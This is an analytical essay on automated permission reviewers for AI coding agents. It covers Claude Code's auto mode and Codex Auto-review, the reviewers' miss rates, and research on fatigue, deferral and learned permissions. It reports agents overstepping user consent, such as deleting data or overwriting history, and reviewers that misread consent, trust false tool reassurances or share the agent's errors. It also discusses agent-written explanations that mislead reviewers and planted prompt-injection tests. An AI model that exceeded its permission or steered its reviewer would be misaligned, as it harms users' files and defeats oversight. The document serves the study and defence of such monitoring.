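Some actions never reach the automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, most actions covered by a user's own rules are allowed, blocked or referred to the user at once. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because it would bypass the reviewer. The agent can also read files and edit most files in its working folder without review, because people can inspect those edits later through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer.

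The review has two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model uses the slower reasoning only for the few that don't.

After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, and auto mode instructs it to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision passes to the user. Some unattended runs have no user to ask, and auto mode originally ended those runs at the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try again.

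Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The human therefore gets fewer questions from the agent as well as fewer routine permission prompts.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

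| Stage | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real violations | Misses, generated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear an action that the first stage flagged, but it can't block one that the first stage let through. By these figures, it cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms and about 11 percent of the violations that the first stage had caught. If 20 of every 10,000 actions are violations, the second stage would avoid about 808 wrong blocks and let through about two more violations. That is worthwhile unless a violation is more than about 390 times as bad as a wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry only once, so permanently destroying someone's photographs could well be more than 390 times as bad.

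The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents about 9 missed violations out of 52. The 95 percent interval for the reviewer's miss rate runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The first-stage miss rate of 6.6 percent doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

The choice of cases could also make the reviewer look better than it is. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

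Even so, the filter could make human review more useful. If 20 of 10,000 actions were violations, the automated reviewer would block about 17 of the violations and 40 acceptable actions. A person who reviewed only those 57 actions would have fewer queries to answer, and nearly 3 in 10 would be violations, compared with 1 in 500 of the original actions. The other three or so violations would still go ahead without anyone seeing them.

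### Danger recognized, consent misread

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who approves one action also hasn't approved similar ones later.

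The office agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating the user's request for more space and approval to delete some temporary files as consent to delete the photographs. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that was an improvement overall.

Under the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says it should continue to apply. Users can also prohibit actions in conversation, but the reviewer has to reread those prohibitions each time, and they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A written rule that forbids the action doesn't have this weakness.

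Ambiguous requests make consent especially hard to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's general aim was clear but the exact targets, scope or risk was not. The reviewer allowed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized actions it evaluated and blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately made authorized and unauthorized targets look alike. They also used artificial tasks and a single agent model, in April 2026. The results still give reason to expect a reviewer to miss more unauthorized actions when a request is vague.

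A good test of whether an automated reviewer considers authorization would keep the action the same and change only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with four authorization contexts for each of 50 scenarios. A reviewer that judged only how dangerous an operation looked would give the same answer in all four contexts.

### Actions that the reviewer never receives

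In the same experiment, 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something fell outside the automated reviewer's coverage, and no check can stop an action that it never receives. The overall miss rate therefore depends on coverage as well as accuracy. If the reviewer receives a share k of all violations and misses a fraction m of those, the share that gets through is

(1 − k) + k · m

If the reviewer receives 90 percent of violations and misses 17 percent of those it receives, about 25 percent of all violations get through. Even with a perfect reviewer, 10 percent would get through because they never reach it. Sending the reviewer every violation would lower the total to 17 percent, a slightly larger reduction than halving its miss rate would achieve.

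Reviewing more actions takes more time and computing power, since each review adds a model call or more work to an existing one. Developers will therefore always exempt some actions. They should base exemptions on whether an action's effects are harmless or easy to reverse, which is a stricter test than whether actions of that kind are usually routine.

### Does the reviewer stay reliable?

There is good evidence that an automated reviewer doesn't tire, and it doesn't get bored after many deletions or impatient to return to other work. In the test with professional testers, auto mode's block rate stayed flat through the session, while the testers' refusal rate fell.

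An automated reviewer never gets tired, but it can still become less reliable. In a long session, it may lose an earlier instruction, as described above. It may also have to judge several attempts at the same goal, because the agent continues after a refusal. Each attempt is another chance for a violation to get through, as with repeated requests to a person, so the limit on consecutive blocks is still useful.

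### Is it better than a typical person?

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from its study of 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands and the testers refused only 13.6 percent. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5 percent. A person reviewing only what auto mode had allowed would therefore probably catch a smaller share of violations than the testers did overall.

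These were clearly dangerous commands, so the study is weaker evidence about actions that are harmful only because of what the user wanted. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. They came from accounts that allowed their data to be used for analysis and training. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

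Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a grade of at least 7 out of 10, which corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison leaves out every session that the safety system didn't flag, so the rates of serious harm depend partly on how often the system flagged each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which caused serious harm, and the system flagged all 10. If it flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions overall, the rates would be about 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe.

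Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The bias could also run the other way, because people may leave auto mode running for longer, giving the agent more chances to cause harm. The grading model could make mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in either percentage. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer than ordinary manual approval, but can't establish that it is.

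Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action closely, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode makes the most sense for users who would otherwise approve everything or turn the checks off.

### Do the agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes?

The premise that the agent and the reviewer make different errors has the weakest support. In auto mode, both models normally come from Anthropic. The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but when Sonnet 5 isn't available, the reviewer can be the same model as the agent. The language-model studies discussed earlier found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer.

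The reviewer's most common miss also seems to be an error it shares with the agent. The agent treats a vague request as permission for a drastic action, and the reviewer interprets the request the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer doesn't prevent this, because both models still read the user's words, and similar training may lead them to interpret those words similarly.

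A shared misjudgment has the same effect as a gap in coverage. If the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake about consent in 10 percent of violations, the reviewer will receive those actions and allow them all.

The available tests differ in how much of this shared error they can detect. Claude had proposed the actions in the 52 real violations, so the 17 percent miss rate includes errors that the agent and the reviewer shared. Claude did not choose the planted commands or the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into recorded coding sessions to test auto mode. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more context about the code and where data could go. Those results may overstate how well the reviewer handles mistakes that the agent tends to make.

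Using a reviewer from another developer might reduce shared errors, but it doesn't give the reviewer any more information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with an agent from Zhipu and a reviewer from OpenAI. In each of its 102 tasks, an apparently ordinary command would run code that also destroyed or overwrote a file. The harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks because the reviewer couldn't see from the command that a file would be damaged.

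Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer what happened. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same agent and reviewer models, harm fell to 6.9 percent.

They also ran Caper outside Claude Code and varied its reviewer's input. Each dangerous task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but harmless code.

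| What the reviewer saw | Harmful outcome | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects observed in the copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A strict reviewer that couldn't observe an action's effects could prevent much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Giving it a prediction of the effects made it safer but no more selective. Observing the actual effects let it distinguish harmful actions from their harmless twins, because it could see, for example, that a deployment tool had also replaced a source file.

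The rate of harm also seems to depend on who judges the effects. YoloFS, the staging file system described earlier, shows the changes to the agent that made them and lets it undo the damage. In this experiment, 35.3 percent of tasks with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 6.9 percent when a separate model judged the effects in the same agent software. This supports having a separate reviewer, although Caper also acted before the changes became permanent and used a different model to judge them.

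Caper can't undo an effect that leaves the isolated copy, so it runs commands without network access. It also observes only one run, and some programs behave differently the next time. With a weaker model as the reviewer, 33.3 percent of tasks ended in harm even when the reviewer saw the effects. But Caper added only about half a second to each approved command, on top of a typical review of 3.2 seconds.

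None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of using a reviewing model from a different developer. To measure it, researchers would keep the agent and the reviewer's information the same, change only the reviewing model's developer, and compare miss rates on violations that the agent itself proposed.

### Models can be too trusting as well

An automated reviewer that reads reports from other tools can develop something like automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that checked code for security flaws. Each model also received notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. Some notes falsely claimed that a flawed function contained the necessary safety check, and others that a repaired function lacked one.

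The false reassurances did more harm than the false alarms. In a follow-up experiment, they lowered four of seven models' detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study, and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Similarly, the AI's missed cancers misled the breast-screening readers, but its false alarms didn't.

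The models seem to have missed false reassurances mainly because they didn't check them. In ordinary audits, one DeepSeek model disputed a false alarm in 80 percent of its answers but a false reassurance in only 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim separately, it rejected 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false reassurances.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first sample, but the gain on new functions was smaller and could have been due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate step and showing the auditor which ones had failed worked better. When the reassurances were false, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent, while an Alibaba model's gain of 6 points was not statistically significant.

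The study covers models from four Chinese developers reading C and C++ functions, so its figures may not apply to permission reviews or to Anthropic's models. Still, if a tool reports that the photographs have a backup, an automated reviewer may stop looking for reasons to object. A developer can have separate software confirm that the backup exists before passing the claim to the reviewer.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

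OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review. Wu and colleagues report that, by default, it reviews only requests to go beyond the agent's restricted workspace. Most of the harm in their tests happened inside the workspace and so would not have been reviewed. Codex therefore relies more on containment than Claude Code, whose reviewer also judges many commands that affect only local files. Containment reduces the number of reviews but doesn't protect valuable files already in the workspace.

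Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the result may no longer hold. Simon Willison (2026), who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster that year, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

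The test is a poor comparison of the two reviewers because the underlying models differed so much. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03 percent without restrictions and about 69 percent lower with Auto-review. The test is therefore better evidence that automatic review helped Codex than that it helped Claude Code.

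## How a remedy for one failure can worsen another

Developers usually combine safeguards, and a change that reduces one kind of failure can increase another. If a developer raises the classifier's cut-off to spare reviewers, the agent carries out more violations without asking. Lowering the cut-off to catch confident errors gives reviewers more queries, which they then read less carefully. Fuller explanations help reviewers understand a query but also give the agent more opportunity to persuade them.

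### A pipeline with two settings

Suppose a company's office agent proposes 10,000 actions over ten working days, and 50 of them are violations. With a low cut-off, the classifier sends one reviewer 2,000 queries, or 200 a day, which include 45 of the violations. With a high cut-off, it sends 200 queries, or 20 a day, which include 30 of the violations.

These counts are illustrative, but the catch rates of 17 and 5 percent below are those of Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. If V is the number of violations, R the share that reach the reviewer and q the reviewer's catch rate, then

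Violations let through = V · (1 − R · q)

The last column of the table shows how many times worse a violation must be than a query before asking is worthwhile, ignoring the loss from wrong refusals.

| Setting | Queries | Violations among them | Catch rate | Violations let through | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide net, tired reviewer | 2,000 | 45 | 5% | 48 | 889 |
| Narrow net, fresh reviewer | 200 | 30 | 17% | 45 | 39 |
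| Narrow net, better reviewer | 200 | 30 | 80% | 26 | 8 |
| Wide net, better reviewer | 2,000 | 45 | 80% | 14 | 56 |

When the classifier flags more actions, it misses 10 percent of violations instead of 40. But slightly more violations get through overall, because the tired reviewer approves nearly all the violations it flags.

The reviewer's catch rate matters most here because it has the most room to improve. With the narrow net and a 17 percent catch rate, about 42 of the 50 violations would still get through even if the reviewer saw all of them. Raising the catch rate to 80 percent without changing the classifier would let only 26 through. At that rate, however, the violations that never reach the reviewer become the larger problem, and the wide net does better.

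A person is unlikely to keep up an 80 percent catch rate over 2,000 queries, but an automated reviewer might, since the block rate of Claude Code's auto mode stayed flat through a session. Sending many queries for review therefore suits an automated reviewer better than a human one.

The ranking of the first two settings could easily change. The wide net stops more violations than the narrow one if its reviewer's catch rate is above 11.3 percent, two-thirds of the rate for the narrow net's reviewer. That is possible if fatigue explains only part of the decline among Anthropic's testers. But with catch rates between 5 and 17 percent, most violations get through at either setting.

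Lowering the cut-off is also an inefficient way to find confident errors. The narrow net's 200 queries include about 6 acceptable actions for each violation. The 1,800 queries that the wide net adds include 119 for each violation, and the remaining 8,000 actions include about 1,600. Confident errors are in that last group because the classifier scores them like ordinary acceptable actions. Random audits and fixed rules for irreversible acts can reach them without overloading the reviewer.

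The narrow net has a further drawback when the agent picks the highest-reward actions from those the classifier clears. It leaves 20 violations in that pool instead of 5, so selecting for reward can pick out more of them.

### Deferral methods that account for workload

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Most research on it assumes that the person's accuracy stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead let accuracy depend on how many cases the person has already handled. Their method, FALCON, uses this count and the image to decide whether the person or an AI classifier should label the image. It maximizes the number of correct labels while keeping the person's share of the work between two limits.

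The people in the experiments are simulated. After a short warm-up, accuracy after ρ cases follows the curve

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − m)))

where w_peak is the highest accuracy, w_base is the lowest, k sets how steeply accuracy falls and m is the workload at the midpoint of the decline. With a peak of 95 percent, a floor of 50 percent, k = 0.09 and m = 100, accuracy is about 94.5 percent after 50 cases, 72.5 percent after 100 and 50.5 percent after 150.

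Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over every division of work between person and classifier. On this measure, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image datasets. When every method was trained on the same fatigue pattern used to test it, FALCON's lead on one of these datasets was 0.8 points for a person who barely tired and 5.0 for one who tired quickly. FALCON also did best when the researchers used a decline measured in radiologists, whose recall fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. But every case in the model is equally tiring, which is unlikely for queries that range from temporary files to a colleague's photographs.

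Accuracy is also a poor target when violations are rare. In the pipeline, an agent that carried out every action without asking would be right 99.5 percent of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead minimizes the cost of errors, so a missed fraud can count for more than a wrong rejection. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then distributes a batch of cases among the reviewers and a classifier to minimize the expected cost without exceeding anyone's capacity.

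With nine simulated fraud analysts reviewing bank-account applications, DeCCaF reduced this cost by 8.4 percent on average. Its estimates were least reliable in the two settings where a missed fraud was about 88 times as bad as a wrong rejection. There, they were worse than chance at telling the analysts' correct decisions from their incorrect ones, and in one setting DeCCaF was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. This is a concern for agents because permanent deletions can involve similarly lopsided losses.

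DeCCaF models analysts who have capacity limits but don't tire, while FALCON treats all errors as equally bad. An agent would need a method that handles both fatigue and unequal losses. Both methods also need correct answers to learn from. Fraud often comes to light eventually, but nobody may ever establish whether colleagues would have accepted a particular deletion.

### Explanations that inform and persuade

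An 80 percent catch rate is a little higher than reviewers achieved with the consequence prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that prompt's median time of 33 seconds, the pipeline's reviewer would spend about 11 minutes a day on the narrow net's queries and almost two hours on the wide net's, so better prompts are much more practical when the agent asks less.

The explanations also have to be accurate. Suppose the agent writes them, and the reviewer catches 50 percent of violations when the explanation is accurate but 5 percent when it makes the violation sound harmless. If a third of the explanations for violations are misleading, the reviewer catches 35 percent overall, still well above the 17 percent caught without explanations. If more than 73 percent are misleading, the reviewer would do better without them. Training an agent on approvals could push the share of misleading explanations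 towards that point. An agent can also mislead the reviewer unintentionally, for example if it wrongly believes that a folder is abandoned and says so in its explanation.

Taking the facts from trusted records and leaving out any recommendation both reduce this risk, but neutral wording isn't enough by itself. The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action without recommending approval, yet participants who answered a query about every action approved 40 percent of the overreach. The norm classifier shouldn't receive these longer explanations.

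### Standing permissions in practice

Reusing reviewers' answers is another way to reduce their workload. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules got fewer queries but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who answered a query about every action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also didn't reliably save time, counting the time they spent setting the rules.

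Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the simulated day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out in this group, and "allow" rules let through only 15. The experiment compared whole arrangements, so it can't show why this group approved so much. Perhaps the rules made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test that. A single simulated day also can't show the harm from a permission that stays in force for months after the user has forgotten it.

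### How an approved violation becomes a confident error

A human's answer can also affect later decisions if the agent uses it as a training label. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses its user's approvals and denials to learn when to stop asking. After each decision, the agent updates a small classifier that uses 13 features of an action, such as the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the number of earlier approvals. For example, five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, while three denials on another file have the opposite effect.

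Hedwig has sensible protections. Its learned classifier can't override fixed rules, users can revoke a single learned preference, and it asks even trusting users about some changes. In a small test with simulated users and 11 file operations, it asked a cautious user about all four changes that a judging model flagged as needing a check, and about two others that the model didn't flag. It asked a permissive user four questions that were unnecessary by the same model's assessment.

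The test measured whether Hedwig followed a user's past decisions, but not whether those decisions were sound. In the test setup, Hedwig also took an approval rate of 90 percent or more as a sign that the user wanted fewer questions. Claude Code users approve more than 90 percent of permission prompts, so a careful user whose agent rarely errs and a user who approves everything without checking could both reach that rate. Shukla and colleagues also record how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish the two.

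The pipeline shows how careless approvals can mislead a classifier. Among the narrow net's 200 queries, 15 percent concern violations, but the reviewer refuses only 17 percent of those. If the reviewer never refuses an acceptable action, a classifier trained on the answers learns

Learned risk = true risk × catch rate = 0.15 × 0.17 ≈ 2.6%

Under the earlier cost rule's 5 percent cut-off, the agent would have asked about these actions if it had estimated their risk correctly. Instead it carries them out, so all 30 violations among them go through, compared with 25 before. An ensemble trained on the same answers wouldn't reveal the error, because all its members would share it. The agent also stops sending the queries that might have corrected it.

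### Do approvals show what users want?

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* gives reasons to doubt that they do. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In that group, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee had stopped caring because the requests looked so similar, and another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours.

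The study supports the researchers' warning that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure more than preference. It can't show how often this happens, because it relied on people's own accounts instead of observing their decisions. The researchers also recruited through professional contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

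Some approvals are probably well considered. In the survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. If that is accurate, approving a deletion is better evidence of what a user wants than approving a request to read a file. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally even when the deletion was justified, so a classifier that treated every refused action as a violation would learn to flag acceptable ones.

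### When reviewers disagree

Even a careful answer may not apply to another reviewer. When Turan had a language model label actions in three reviewer roles (cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded), the agreement between the roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

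For example, if chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would correspond to about 71 percent agreement. In pairwise comparisons, the cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71). The pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47), mainly because that role tolerated more risk. A permission learned from a tolerant user could therefore be wrong for a cautious colleague.

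The evidence is too weak to support Turan's conclusion that these actions have no single correct label. The same model played all three roles, and its instructions gave each role a different attitude to risk, so the instructions themselves caused some of the disagreement. Turan also deliberately included many hard cases, 54 of them ambiguous. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these roles did. Higher agreement between the roles wouldn't prove the labels right, because a single model can make the same mistake in every role.

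People can agree closely on narrower questions. To test software that sorts tools by their consequences, Yan had three people label 120 tools. Their kappa was 0.89 both on whether a tool handles sensitive data and on whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. They used written definitions to judge what a tool can do, not whether an action was acceptable, so this kappa isn't directly comparable with one for acceptability. Still, the contrast suggests storing the facts behind an approval, such as who owned the files and whether a backup existed, separately from the decision. Another reviewer can then reuse the facts without adopting the first reviewer's tolerance for risk.

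### Safer ways to reuse answers

A developer can weight each answer by the reviewer's measured catch rate. If an action has a risk p of being a violation and a reviewer with catch rate q approves it, the remaining risk is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

This again assumes that the reviewer never refuses an acceptable action. If the risk of a violation starts at 15 percent, one approval by a reviewer who catches 80 percent of violations lowers it to 3.4 percent, but one by a reviewer who catches 17 percent lowers it only to 12.8 percent. With reviewers of the second kind, five independent approvals of the same action would still leave a risk of 6.5 percent, and getting below 5 percent would take seven. Repeated clicks by one habituated user aren't independent, so even a hundred might lower the risk little more than the first did.

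Planting violations among the cases makes it possible to measure a reviewer's catch rate, but it adds queries. A reviewer who catches 5 of 30 planted violations has a measured rate of 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 34 percent. The measured rate also depends on which cases the reviewer gets. Alves and colleagues point out that a system that sends the hardest cases to its best reviewer will make that reviewer look worse. They suggest periodically giving every reviewer randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison but gives up some of the benefit of matching cases to reviewers.

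Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistaken permission. If a permission covers ten deletions a week and 2 percent are violations, about ten violations go through in a year. If it expires after a week, the expected number is 0.2 before the user can object again. However, a user with 40 such permissions would get 40 renewal requests a week and might approve them out of habit. To reduce the number of requests, permissions for easily reversed actions can last longer. A renewal request could also list what the agent has done under the permission. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9 percent of respondents wanted a lasting record of agents' activity.

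The strongest protection against learned errors is to keep audited labels apart from routine approvals and train the norm classifier only on the audited ones, but this leaves far fewer labels. If auditors with full information examined 50 of the narrow net's queries, they would expect to find 7 or 8 violations, and the 95 percent interval for the true rate would be roughly 8 to 27 percent. The reviewer's 200 routine answers would give a narrower interval of about 1 to 6 percent, which excludes the true rate of 15 percent.

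A system can still use routine approvals to remember a narrow preference for an afternoon, as long as they don't lower an action's violation score. Turan suggests also using the log of approvals, refusals and missed violations to adjust thresholds and propose new rules, with a fresh evaluation before any rule takes effect. That evaluation would need audited labels, because a rule learned from careless approvals would score well when tested against them.
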